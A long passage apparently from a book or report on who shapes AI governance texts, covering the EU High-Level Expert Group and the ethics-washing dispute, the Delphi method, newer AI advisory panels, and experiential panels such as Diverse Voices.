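- Drafting groups write a text and then disband. UNESCO's 24 experts were one.
- Standing advisory bodies advise a government or international organisation for years, on whatever questions come up.
- Rating panels score a list of proposals in several rounds, often without meeting.
- Company councils advise the firm that appointed them.

Drafting groups usually have the most control over wording, because everyone who comments later starts from their text.

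### Writing the EU guidelines

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, is probably the best-documented drafting group in the field. The European Commission called for members in March 2018 and planned a group of up to 30. Nearly 500 people applied, and in June the Commission appointed 52, as Rugani (2023) recounts in *Potentialities and Margins for Improvement of the European AI Alliance*.

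Counts of the group's industry members differ. Metzinger (2019), a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, listed 23 from companies. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, also counted lobbying associations and reached 26, exactly half the members. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) also gives 26 from business, but out of 56, presumably because it includes people who joined as replacements. Thierry Breton, then the responsible commissioner, gave the official figures for the final membership in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (2022).

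| Count | Total | Business | Academia | Civil society and public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzinger, March 2019 | 52 | 23 | 19 | 10 |
| Klöver and Fanta, with lobbying associations | 52 | 26 | not given | 10 |
| EUobserver | 56 | 26 | 21 | 9 |
| Breton, final membership | 50 | 23 | 17 | 10 |

Metzinger labelled his ten in the last column "civil society", but Breton's ten consist of six from civil society and four from government or public authorities. Civil society organisations therefore held about one seat in eight. The European Trade Union Confederation got a seat only because a smaller union gave up its place. EUobserver reports that, according to internal documents, the Commission had first planned for more civil society experts and fewer companies.

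#### From ten requirements to seven

The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018, six months after the group was appointed. The draft already had the structure of the final text, with ethical principles, requirements that follow from them, and questions for checking a system. It contained five principles, beginning with "do good", and ten requirements.

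Anyone who registered with the European AI Alliance, an online forum run by the European Commission, could comment until 1 February 2019. The consultation lasted about six weeks, including the Christmas holidays. It drew more than 500 comments according to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), and 506 according to Rugani. According to the timetable in Metzinger's slides, the group would meet on 14 February to seek agreement in principle on the first two of three chapters. Members and staff thus had 13 days to read the comments, or about 39 a day. AlgorithmWatch's reply to the consultation, *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*, mentions critics who thought the group had too little time to deliberate and objected to its 14 parallel working groups.

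The final guidelines appeared on 8 April 2019. The group had removed "do good" as a principle because not every legitimate use of AI, such as basic research, has to do good directly. It had also added a section on conflicts between principles. For example, a vendor that publishes its ranking criteria helps rejected applicants challenge a decision, but also helps others game the software.

The ten requirements became seven, mostly through mergers. Human oversight joined human autonomy, robustness joined safety, privacy joined data governance, and "design for all" joined non-discrimination. Transparency and accountability stayed separate. The only new requirement was societal and environmental well-being, under which developers should treat the environment and other sentient beings as stakeholders.

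Rugani credits the consultation with making the group more ambitious. He shows convincingly that the text changed after the comments came in, but it is harder to tell which changes the comments caused, because the members were negotiating with each other during the same weeks.

#### The pilot

The guidelines ended with a trial version of the group's assessment list, which more than 350 stakeholders helped pilot between 26 June and 1 December 2019. The European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* lists three ways to give feedback: an online survey, examples of good practice sent through the AI Alliance, and in-depth interviews. Stix (2021), in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, reports 50 day-long interviews with selected companies and separate surveys for technical and non-technical stakeholders. She notes that most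 groups writing AI principles ask for feedback only before they start, if at all, so a second round after publication was unusual.

The pilot led to the final list of July 2020, which is much more detailed than the trial version and easier to adapt to a particular use. It gives more guidance on legal compliance and specific risks, and it came with a prototype web tool. One would expect these improvements from people who had tried to fill in the list. For example, a vendor of hiring software could report that a question about fairness was too vague to answer. A rejected applicant could not give this kind of feedback because they had no system to try the list on.

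The requirements then had an influence that few voluntary principles have. Stix finds that they formed the basis for the legal obligations on high-risk systems in the Commission's early plans for a law. But EUobserver reports that the Commission used only five of the seven in its April 2021 proposal and left out environmental and social well-being, which it called "too vague for a legal act". This was the only requirement that the group had added after the public consultation.

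### The charge of ethics washing

Metzinger defines ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Unlike in participation-washing, participants might rewrite the whole document, as long as it helps to delay or avoid legislation.

His main evidence concerns "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should rule out. The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to propose some. After several workshops, their list included autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide the fact that they are AI. According to EUobserver, the chair, a former Nokia executive, then told Metzinger to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Metzinger says that industry members had given an ultimatum: "this word will not be in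 the document, or we are leaving." The final text refers to critical concerns instead.

Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, gave a similar account and thought the group was too dominated by industry. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had worked with Metzinger on proposals that did not reach the final version, wrote in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) that he shared Metzinger's disappointment. In an opinion piece excerpted in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on the subject.

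Ethics specialists in the group, as well as industry, pushed for deletions. Metzinger and others had also written a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become conscious or escape human control. Klöver and Fanta report that two of the specialists, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if it stayed. The group reduced the section to a footnote.

#### The replies

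Breton answered that the group had to produce policy and investment recommendations as well as the ethics guidelines, and that even the guidelines involved much besides ethics. He wrote that the Commission therefore needed companies of different types and sizes from different sectors. This is a good reason to include companies, but a weaker one for giving them 23 of 50 seats and civil society six, since consumers and workers also differ between sectors.

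Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of DigitalEurope, a lobbying association for technology companies, called the membership very diverse. Orgalim, an industry association with a seat, welcomed the guidelines as "consensual ethical principles" in *Europe's technology industries call for stronger sectoral approach* (2019). Floridi (2019) described them as a benchmark for what counts as ethically good AI in the EU. EUobserver later found that at least nine of the academic and civil society members belonged to institutions funded by large technology companies. Floridi and Andrea Renda, two of the academics it named, answered that no funder had influenced their work.

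Another reply is that the group stated in the draft that it did not intend the guidelines to replace or deter regulation. Metzinger's definition depends on intentions, and industry members may have wanted vague guidelines without expecting them to prevent a law. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 to finish the guidelines, which caused some delay, but the Commission still proposed a binding law two years after the guidelines appeared. The proposal included bans on social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, on live facial recognition by police in public places, so two of the deleted red lines returned in a form that courts can enforce.

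The charge therefore failed as a prediction that ethics would replace law, but it is much stronger as a description of how the group worked. When a group wants every member to sign its text, any member willing to walk out has a veto, and a company that would prefer no text loses little by threatening to leave.

Metzinger later made a different complaint, together with Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, they protested that the Commission had released its 2020 policy paper on AI without waiting for the group's final results. Members learned of the paper from the press. The two philosophers concluded that the few ethicists among the 52 had been "nothing but a fig leaf". The group's requirements did shape the law, however, which suggests that the text it produced had more influence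 than its members did.

The phrase "ethics washing" is now used far beyond this case. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, warns that criticism of AI can itself obscure people's responsibility for the values these systems embody. That is a fair warning about general complaints, but Metzinger's was specific, since he said who had asked for which words to be removed.

### The Delphi method

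An ultimatum works only if the others know who is making it. The Delphi method, which researchers at the American institute RAND developed in the 1950s, keeps members' opinions anonymous. The usual procedure is:

1. The organisers choose a panel and compile a list of proposals, from published research or from the members' own suggestions.
2. Each member rates every proposal alone, for instance from 1 (leave out) to 9 (essential), and may give reasons.
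3. The organisers send everyone a summary of the ratings and reasons, without names.
4. The members rate the proposals again, and may keep or change their earlier ratings.
5. The organisers adopt the proposals that reach a set level of agreement. They drop or reword the others, and may run another round.

Suppose an accessibility specialist on the labour ministry's panel rates "test the software with screen readers" 9 and a famous professor rates it 3. In a meeting, other panellists might side with the professor because of his reputation. A Delphi survey shows them both ratings and the reasons for each, but not who gave them, and the specialist may have the better reason. The professor can also change his mind without the other panellists noticing.

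However, ratings can converge for poor reasons. A member who sees that her rating is far from the median may move towards it because she doubts herself, or because she is on the third questionnaire and wants to finish. Organisers can partly guard against this by asking members to explain any change. Anonymity also doesn't remove the influence of whoever chose the panel or wrote the list.

#### FUTURE-AI

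Health researchers often use expert panels. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir et al., 2025) is a guideline for AI in healthcare that 117 experts from 50 countries developed over two years in a modified Delphi process. The experts included AI scientists, clinical researchers, biomedical ethicists and social scientists. They agreed on six principles (fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability) and 30 recommended practices, which cover a tool's life from design to monitoring in hospitals. One practice is to engage stakeholders throughout.

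The guideline rates practices as "recommended" or "highly recommended", with separate ratings for early research and for tools close to use with patients. A research team with a first prototype can therefore see which practices are less urgent at its stage.

A panel has to decide how much agreement is enough, and there is no theory for setting the threshold. *Defining Consensus* (Diamond et al., 2014) examined 100 Delphi studies. Of the 98 that aimed to assess consensus, 72 defined it, and 64 of those did so in advance. The most common definition was a percentage of members in agreement, with a median threshold of 75 per cent.

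The choice can matter a great deal. The following votes are invented, but they use a panel of FUTURE-AI's size.

| Proposal | In favour, of 117 | Share | Passes at 70% | Passes at 80% | Passes at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record where the training data came from | 112 | 96% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the tool in a second hospital | 104 | 89% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report accuracy by ethnic group | 92 | 79% | Yes | No | No |
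| Let patients help decide the tool's purpose | 84 | 72% | Yes | No | No |
| Publish the code | 70 | 60% | No | No | No |

With the same votes, the guideline has four items at a 70 per cent threshold and one at 90 per cent. Higher thresholds tend to keep the uncontroversial items and make proposals easier to block. Stopping a proposal takes 36 members at 70 per cent, 24 at 80 per cent and 12 at 90 per cent. If organisers chose the threshold after seeing the votes, they would in effect be choosing the guideline's contents.

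Whether a panel reaches consensus depends on its membership as well as its threshold. Suppose the 84 votes for involving patients came from all 12 patients on the panel and 72 of the other 105 members. If each group went on voting in the same proportions, a panel of 117 would need 44 patients for the proposal to pass at 80 per cent. Readers therefore need to know both who was on the panel and what cut-off it used. It would help if panels also published the proposals that narrowly failed.

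### Bodies appointed in 2025 and 2026

Newer panels differ widely in who appoints the members and what the members are supposed to be.

| Body | Size | Who appoints | Basis of membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act scientific panel | Up to 60 | European Commission | Independent experts |
| EU AI Act advisory forum | Chosen stakeholders and five permanent public or standards bodies | European Commission, except for the permanent members | Commercial and non-commercial interests |
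| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 | UN General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Experts in a personal capacity |
| European Group on Ethics | Up to 15 under its 2021 mandate | European Commission | Experts in a personal capacity |
| OpenAI's council on well-being | 8 at its launch | OpenAI | Researchers and specialists |
| Canada's National Council on AI | 13 | The prime minister | Researchers, executives, investors and public servants |

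The EU now separates two roles that its 2018 group combined. Members of the AI Act's scientific panel must be independent of companies that provide AI and must publish a declaration of interests. The Commission refused EUobserver's request to see the declarations of the 2018 group's members. The new panel can alert the Commission's AI Office to serious risks from general-purpose models. The European Commission (2025) called for members with expertise that would help to enforce the Act. The panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

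Independence rules are useful but have limits. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, warns of companies' influence on the panel. Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher who has compared the lobbying of technology and tobacco companies, told EUobserver that money can have an influence without changing anyone's view, because academics who are critical of the companies are less likely to apply for jobs that the companies fund. If he is right, a panel could exclude everyone with a conflict of interest and still draw on a field in which company-friendly views are more common than they would be without that funding.

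The AI Act's advisory forum represents stakeholders' interests. The Act calls for a balance between commercial and non-commercial members, and between small and large firms. On 16 November 2026 the members elected one non-commercial and one commercial co-chair, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The first works for the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organisation, and the second for a Portuguese AI analytics company. The 2018 group had a single chair, who sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP.

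The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed the 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants in February 2026. The vote on the appointments was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The panel summarises research in reports that must be relevant to policy but may not recommend policies, which makes it easier for governments that disagree on policy to accept the same report.

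The European Group on Ethics recommends policy, either at the European Commission's request or on its own initiative. Its secretariat first works out with officials what they need, and a support team gathers knowledge. The group then drafts its advice, receives feedback and delivers the result. On 16 November 2026 the group and the EU's chief scientific advisers issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They accept that low-risk uses of AI may develop faster, but want stronger testing and human oversight for uses that are highly autonomous or hard to reverse. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems without relying on the companies that make them.

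#### Company councils

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025. The eight members work in fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction, and advise the company on what healthy interaction with AI looks like for people of different ages. OpenAI said it remained responsible for its decisions. This is consultation on Arnstein's ladder, or placation if a seat on a council counts as more than being consulted.

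Unlike most outside bodies, a company council can hear about a product before release, while it is still easy to change. But the council depends on the company for its information and its existence. In 2019, Google cancelled an advisory council on responsible AI a week after announcing it, because of a public outcry over it. The critics may have been right, but the episode shows how easily a company can end a council. A council would be harder to ignore if its members had the right to publish their advice and the company had to reply in writing when it rejected that advice.

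#### Canada's National Council on AI

On 2 October 2026 Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, named 13 people to a new National Council on AI, including one who has a seat because of another office they hold. His office said in *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the council would advise on faster adoption of AI, strong national companies, computing infrastructure, safety and the protection of democracy. Ministers and departments remain accountable for decisions.

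The members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Gillian Hadfield, who works on AI alignment and governance. Others are a co-founder of a venture capital firm, an adviser at the consulting firm McKinsey, a former banker, a former national security adviser and Carney's former principal secretary. BNN Bloomberg's *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'* (2026) reports that this is at least the fourth AI council the Liberal government has appointed, and that Carney will help set its agenda. His interest makes the advice more likely to be read. It also limits how independent the council can be, because members who spend their meetings on speeding up adoption have less time to ask where the government should not use AI.

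Later that month, civil society groups objected in an open letter, AI by All's *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*. They sorted the members by sector and found government, academia, finance, technology and consulting well represented, but nobody clearly designated to represent civil society or community organisations. They argue that the council lacks knowledge of social policy, mental health, environmental effects and how inequality becomes entrenched. They ask for a separate process with First Nations, Inuit and Métis governments, and for seats for groups including labour, disability communities, young people and human rights organisations.

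The argument about missing knowledge is convincing. A council that advises on how all Canadians can prosper from AI would surely benefit from someone who has studied unemployment. Adding seats is a less certain remedy. The letter lists nine kinds of group apart from Indigenous peoples, and one seat for each would bring the council to 22 members, with the new members still in the minority. They would hear about plans early and could object in public, which has some value. But they could not speak for such large groups unless they had the time and money to consult them.

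### Is there such a thing as expertise in ethics?

A statistician on the labour ministry's panel could establish that the ranking software rejects carers twice as often as other applicants. A philosopher could point out that the vendor excuses career gaps for military service but not for childcare, without giving a reason. Someone would still have to decide how much extra work recruiters should do to spare one carer an unfair rejection, and it is not obvious that anyone is an expert in that.

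Peter Singer argued in *Moral Experts* (1972) that people can be experts in morality. In his view, moral philosophers are trained to spot bad arguments, they understand moral concepts, and they have time to think about moral problems and collect the relevant facts. People with these advantages should reach sound conclusions more often than people without them.

Ethicists' expertise is hard to check because there is no record of how often they have been right, as there is for weather forecasters. The indirect evidence is mixed. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers and other people. The order should make no difference to a careful reasoner, but it swayed the philosophers' judgments at least as much as everyone else's. Specialists also disagree. In the EU group, Metzinger thought it irresponsible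 to omit long-term risks, while Dignum and Floridi threatened to leave if the group kept them.

Many ethics advisers claim less than Singer did. Nils-Eric Sahlin, vice-chair of the European Group on Ethics, recommends a "humble Socratic approach" in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *From Ethical Analysis to Policy Impact*, a summary of a discussion in November 2026. He thinks advisers should be open about gaps in knowledge, state the values behind each piece of advice and help officials clarify the question. Margit Sutrop, a philosopher and member of the Estonian parliament, similarly sees the adviser's task as helping decision-makers examine the values and assumptions in their decisions.

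This modest expertise is real, and it is a good reason to appoint more than four ethicists to a group of 52 writing ethics guidelines. It doesn't give the ethicists' final preferences extra weight. An official can accept a statistician's figure on trust, but if an ethicist tells her that a use of AI is wrong, she needs to know why, because she will have to defend the decision to people who never appointed the ethicist. A panel should therefore publish its arguments and disagreements along with its conclusions. The EU group did so once, in the footnote on long-term risks, where it recorded that some members took these risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic.

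### Expert and representative at once

The Commission chose members of the 2018 group on different grounds. Some sat in a personal capacity and had to be free of conflicts of interest. Others had to show that they could represent a position shared by a set of stakeholders, and organisations could also send representatives. Metzinger, a philosopher, represented the European University Association and its 850 universities. He was presumably giving his own view as an ethicist when he argued for red lines, since the universities are unlikely to have agreed on which uses of AI to forbid.

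One person can serve as both an expert and a representative as long as the two roles require the same thing. A union's specialist in workplace software may know more than any professor about how ranking tools treat older workers, and may also speak for the union's members. The roles would conflict if new test results convinced her that the software treats older applicants better than human recruiters do, while her union's policy was to ban it. She should then report the results as an expert, but defend the policy as a representative until the union changes it.

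The Delphi method worsens the conflict between acting as an independent expert and representing a group. Anonymous ratings let independent experts change their minds without embarrassment, but a representative's ratings need to be public so that the people she represents can find out how she voted.

The EU avoids most of this problem by separating its scientific panel from its advisory forum, so that each member knows which job to do. The role of Canada's council is less clear, because the prime minister's office said that it would "bring together public and private stakeholders" and also described its advice as expert. Even the EU's forum draws its members from stakeholders with recognised expertise in AI, which few job applicants have. The Canadian letter-writers reply that civil society has its own expertise, including direct experience of the systems. But direct experience does not make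 someone a representative either. A blind applicant who could tell the ministry's panel what the software did to her CV still could not say what other blind applicants want unless someone had asked them.

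## Panels of people with direct experience

An experiential panel is a small group that an organiser picks because its members live with a circumstance that a system or policy affects, or work closely with people who do. In the hiring example, the labour ministry might invite two former prisoners looking for work and an adviser who helps former prisoners apply for jobs. They could tell the ministry how its draft rules on ranking software would work for people with a criminal record.

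Such a meeting can look like a focus group, but members of an experiential panel read the draft beforehand and criticise it in detail, as reviewers would. *Methods for Inclusion*, an article from Partnership on AI, a non-profit with partners in industry, universities and civil society, explains that companies hold focus groups to learn what potential customers want from the next version of a product. The moderator of a focus group is mainly interested in the customers' reactions.

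Members of these panels know a subject from living with it, and members of expert panels know it from study or professional work. A professor of disability law knows how courts treat employers, while a blind applicant knows that the upload form stops working with a screen reader on page three. Some people have both kinds of knowledge. A citizens' panel is chosen by lottery, so it might include no former prisoners. That is acceptable if a ministry wants the public's judgment on its rules, but not if it wants to know how a ranking tool affects people with convictions.

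### The Diverse Voices method

The Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington developed a procedure for such panels, called Diverse Voices, in 2015. It borrows from usability testing, where a few evaluators quickly find many, though not all, of an interface's faults. The lab treats a policy document as a design that can be improved in the same way. The lab's *Diverse Voices* (2017), which introduces a how-to guide, promises better documents but does not claim to represent every perspective.

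Facilitators begin with a draft that is almost ready for public comment and that its author is willing to change. They may remove technical footnotes. They may also make the draft look less finished, because people criticise a rough draft more freely.

Next they list the groups the technology could affect, including people who would never use it. They then narrow the list, giving priority to groups that could suffer serious harm and have nobody else to represent them when policy is made. For rules on hiring software, this would favour former prisoners over union members, who probably already have a lobbyist through their union. The method calls for at least three groups, each with its own panel.

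A panel has three or more members, at least one of whom must live with the circumstance in question. The others may be relatives or people who work for organisations that serve the group. Facilitators look for a mix of ages and backgrounds and send out the draft at least two weeks before the meeting.

The session lasts 90 minutes. Two facilitators explain that the aim is to improve the wording that policymakers will read. They show short videos and cartoons of the technology so that people who have never come across it can join in. They then ask for first impressions. The group spends the remaining hour or so on the draft, which the facilitators go through section by section, asking what is missing, what doesn't work and what mistakes the current wording could lead a policymaker to make. The facilitators don't share their own opinions.

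Afterwards, the facilitators mark every passage in the full transcript that concerns the draft, label the passages that make the same point and group the labels into themes. The author receives a memo in which each point has a title, a summary, quotations and page references. Once the author has revised the draft, the panellists see the final version and can tell the facilitators if something still worries them.

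Each facilitator spends about 40 hours on a panel, mostly on recruitment and synthesis, and each panellist spends about six. Three panels, each with two facilitators and three panellists, would take about 240 hours of the facilitators' time and 54 hours of the panellists'. The author only has to supply the draft, read the memos and make any changes.

### Augmented reality

The lab first tried the method on a white paper by its colleagues about augmented reality (AR), which overlays digital information on the physical world. It held panels on disability, imprisonment and women's experience.

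The disability panel found a fault in the definition of augmented reality (AR) as technology that adds information to what a user normally perceives. For a blind person, a headset that describes a room in sound takes the place of sight. This matters for regulation because a government that sees AR as a luxury might require headsets to switch off in public toilets to protect privacy, and a blind user would lose the device that was guiding her. If the law treats the headset as assistive technology, she may have a right to use it.

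Members of the imprisonment panel feared that police would use AR to call up background checks on everyone in view, so that people would continue to be punished after their release. They also proposed using AR to bring university teaching into prisons, which the authors had not considered.

The women's panel thought hands-free AR directions would help them feel more secure, since they would no longer have to stare at a phone to follow a map. They also saw AR as a discreet way to record abuse. These views surprised the facilitators, who had expected the women to worry about surveillance in public places.

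Ryan Calo, the white paper's lead author, said the panels had a substantial effect. He and his co-authors changed the definition of AR to include substituting for a missing sense. They also replaced a planned example about training quarterbacks at Stanford with one about education in prisons, and discussed the possible gain in women's security alongside the possible loss of privacy.

Keeping both points about women was wise. In the plaza study described earlier, more women than men worried about privacy. Three panellists were too few to show that most women feel otherwise, but they did identify a benefit the authors had overlooked.

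The panels also missed a problem that arose with Pokémon Go, an AR game released after the white paper. Many young men of colour were uncomfortable playing it because it sent them to unfamiliar places, possibly at night, pointing a phone around. Calo concluded that organisers might need a panel on race every time they use the method.

### Automated driving

The second document was a paper by Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, on how governments can promote automated driving. The facilitators considered seven groups and chose young people, people who do not drive cars and people on extremely low incomes. They passed over older people and fleet drivers, who already had advocacy groups.

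The youth panel worried that data from the cars would expose teenagers' impulsive behaviour to their parents and the police, and that the consequences would be worse for teenagers already in trouble. Its members also asked who would be liable if every passenger in a car was a child. The non-drivers objected that Smith assumed automated cars were justified and gave few reasons for them beyond economic ones.

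The panel on extremely low incomes gave the sharpest criticism. Smith had suggested higher fuel taxes, less subsidised parking, higher minimum insurance and stricter enforcement of existing laws. One panellist called this part of the paper "very punitive". Another, a mother of two small children, said she could not take them grocery shopping by bus and would drive an unregistered, uninsured car if such rules came in.

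Smith found the exercise valuable but did not revise his paper. He had already acknowledged that some of his policies could hurt poor people in the near term, and he still thought driving was too cheap, because its price leaves out costs such as accidents. He had deliberately left out the question of whether automated cars were a good thing. Since the facilitators had no revised version to send round, the panellists heard nothing more.

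That silence is worse than the author's refusal. Smith had reasons for rejecting the advice, and the woman who had explained her shopping trips deserved to hear them. Under the procedure, panellists get an answer only if the author makes changes, so those whose advice the author rejects are the least likely to learn why.

The inventors call the authors' response in the two cases mixed. The more successful case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the white paper's authors worked at the same lab as the facilitators. In a more encouraging later case, a committee in Washington State asked the lab to help it revise its principles for how courts acquire and use technology. After panels with former prisoners, immigrants, rural communities and legal professionals, the committee added two principles, on human touch and on access in different languages. Authors who ask for criticism are presumably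 more willing to act on it, so an organiser would benefit from getting the author to promise a written reply before recruiting anyone.

The inventors admit several other limits. Facilitators choose the groups and the videos and decide what goes into the memo, so they can misunderstand a panellist or pass on their own blind spots. A single meeting may not bring out every serious concern, and a written summary may not convey how strongly people feel. Panellists never speak to the author directly, although this may make some of them franker. The sessions are also poorly suited to some people, such as young children, people with dementia and people who can barely read.

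### The ABOUT ML panels

In late 2019 the Partnership on AI used Diverse Voices on ABOUT ML, its guidance on how developers should document machine-learning systems, for example by recording where the training data came from. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document* describes who sat on the three panels that the lab's team held in Seattle. On one panel, a rideshare driver, a medical student and an office administrator spoke as lay users. Another had five people on low incomes and two professionals who served such communities. The third had five people who helped to buy technology for public bodies or non-profit organisations.

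The third panel, made up of technology buyers, only loosely fits the idea of a panel of people with direct experience. Buyers are hardly a marginalised group, and their knowledge comes from their jobs, as experts' knowledge does. But they could tell the Partnership on AI whether a public library would be able to use the documentation to compare two products, a task that the engineers who write such documentation may never have had to do.

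Buyers who accepted the invitation would read the document for one to two hours, meet for two hours and spend another one to two hours on the revised version. According to Partnership on AI's *Diverse Voices Process and Artifacts*, they would receive $200, or $33 to $50 an hour.

The *ABOUT ML Reference Document* opens with coloured boxes that explain technical matters in simpler language, an idea the Partnership on AI credits to the panels. The boxes make the document easier to read, but they don't show whether the panels changed what developers are asked to record.

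Partnership on AI found that the panels had pointed out possible harms and uses nobody had considered. It also found that the method took a lot of time and money and was unsuitable for some stages of a project. Even careful facilitators cannot guarantee that a finished product will reflect what panellists said.

### Two guides for developers

Two newer guides cover engagement more broadly, but much of their advice concerns the people who sit on experiential panels. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* (2025) consists largely of questions for companies to ask themselves, and an interactive version adds recommended practices for different kinds of model. The *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and SocietyInside, is for companies, governments and charities. ECNL tested an earlier version with the social media platform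 Discord and the city of Amsterdam.

More than 300 individuals and groups contributed to ECNL's framework, while the Partnership on AI relied on a task force of 18 for its guide, followed by public comments. Park acknowledges in *Guidance for Inclusive AI* that all 18 worked professionally in AI and digital technology, unlike many of the people companies would consult. Most of the 18 did identify as members of marginalised groups.

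#### Recruitment

ECNL and SocietyInside suggest starting with the people a system affects most, then moving on to those it affects less. They suggest asking who cannot easily avoid the system and who would have to change their behaviour because of it. For hiring software, the first question might lead to people who apply for low-paid jobs at large employers, since several of those employers could use the same vendor's software to rank them.

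The Partnership on AI pays more attention to who chooses the participants. It tells companies to publish their selection criteria, let people object to exclusions and invite some participants who openly criticise the company or AI. It also warns against relying on the company's own staff. A disabled employee is easy to reach, but she may hold back criticism to protect her job, and her income and education may differ from those of most disabled people.

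Recruiting beyond the usual contacts is difficult even for specialists. ECNL and Discord consulted outsiders about machine-learning models that detect abuse and harassment, with a focus on teenagers. ECNL's *From theory to practice* (2025) lists five consultations. Three took place at international events, with technical experts, campaigners and specialists in content moderation, and a fourth brought experts to Discord's headquarters. The fifth, an online youth consultation, was the only one that mainly concerned teenagers. ECNL acknowledges that it relied heavily on existing partnerships because it was short of staff time.

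#### Pay

Both guides favour paying participants and covering costs such as travel and childcare. ECNL and SocietyInside also ask whether the payment extends to civil society groups, which otherwise provide staff time for free. The Partnership on AI also asks whether participants will share in the benefits if the product makes a profit, and suggests a "data dividend" for people who supply training data.

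The University of Washington's panellists received nothing for the augmented reality panels and $150 each for the automated driving panels. Paying panellists does not make the method much more expensive. If the labour ministry paid $200 to each member of three five-person panels, the fees would total $3,000, while the facilitators' 240 hours would cost $12,000 at $50 an hour. Not paying the panellists would save a fifth of the total, but the ministry would lose the applicants who cannot afford to give up six hours without pay.

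A fee may count as income for someone on means-tested benefits, so organisers should ask participants before paying them. In the Discord project, administrative tasks such as arranging gift cards and other compensation took ECNL longer than it had expected. Discord paid the participants and their travel costs, while grants from two foundations funded ECNL's own work. ECNL's salaries therefore did not depend on the company it was advising, but ECNL still relied on Discord for access and meeting costs.

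#### Safety

ECNL and SocietyInside note that in some countries even attending a meeting about human rights may put people at physical risk. They ask how organisers will protect participants such as refugees, political dissidents and journalists. Their technical advice includes removing names from the data or replacing them with pseudonyms.

Partnership on AI gives more attention to what may happen to participants afterwards. It asks how they could be harmed if their link with the company became public, whether they are safe from retaliation if they expose a problem, and whether they can withdraw their contributions after the meeting. It also suggests access to mental health professionals and, for people at risk of prosecution, legal support.

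The main danger for the ministry's panel would probably be a careless record. A former prisoner might explain that he left a conviction off an application because the software rejected him whenever he mentioned it. If the memo quoted him in enough detail to identify him, he could lose his job. The facilitators should let him check the memo before the vendor or an employer sees it, even though this adds to everyone's work.

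#### Reporting back

The Partnership on AI asks companies how often they will update participants, whether participants can correct the company's account of what they said, and whether participants can veto a product. But a company could answer "never" to the first question and "no" to the other two without contradicting the guidance.

ECNL and SocietyInside are more demanding. They want organisers to record which suggestions they accept, explain why they reject the others and then listen to participants' response to those decisions. This would have filled the gap in the automated driving case. When ECNL announced the framework, it went further and called engagement meaningful only if it leads to a concrete result, such as a changed or abandoned product. This definition is too strict, since a genuine consultation can leave a good draft unchanged. The reasons an organiser gives for rejecting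 suggestions are a fairer test of whether it listened.

The Amsterdam pilot concerned "scan bikes", bicycles that carry an image recognition system through public spaces. Residents recommended lights and recognisable stickers so that people could tell what the bikes were, and the city added them. Discord promised to use the advice and to report on changes to its products. ECNL could only make recommendations and did not audit the company.

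### Can three people speak for a group?

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished between standing for people by resembling them and acting for them. A blind applicant resembles other blind applicants in one important respect. A sighted official of a blind people's organisation does not, but she may act for its members if she pursues their interests and responds to what they want. Pitkin thought resemblance was not enough, partly because people can be held to account only for what they do.

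Members of a panel of people with direct experience mostly represent others by resembling them. That is enough for finding faults, since a blind applicant needs nobody's permission to report that hiring software could not read her CV, but it does not entitle her to make concessions for others. If the vendor offered to fix the problem only for large employers, she could give her opinion of the offer but could not accept it on behalf of other blind applicants, because they did not choose her and cannot replace her.

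Three people is a small panel even for finding faults. Suppose a fault affects one in ten members of a group and the panel is a random sample of that group. The chance that at least one of three panel members has met the fault is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. With six members it is 47 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent takes 29. If the fault affects half the group, a panel of three has an 88 per cent chance of including someone who has met it. A small panel is therefore good at finding common problems, but a lack of reports from it is weak evidence that there are no rare ones.

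The panels described above often had fewer than three members with direct experience. The counts below are based on the organisers' descriptions, so they may leave out members whose experience the organisers did not mention.

| Panel | Members | With direct experience |
|---|---|---|
| Augmented reality: disability | 3 | 1 |
| Augmented reality: imprisonment | 3 | 1 |
| Augmented reality: women | 3 | 3 |
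| Automated driving: young people | 3 | 1 |
| Automated driving: non-drivers | 3 | 3 |
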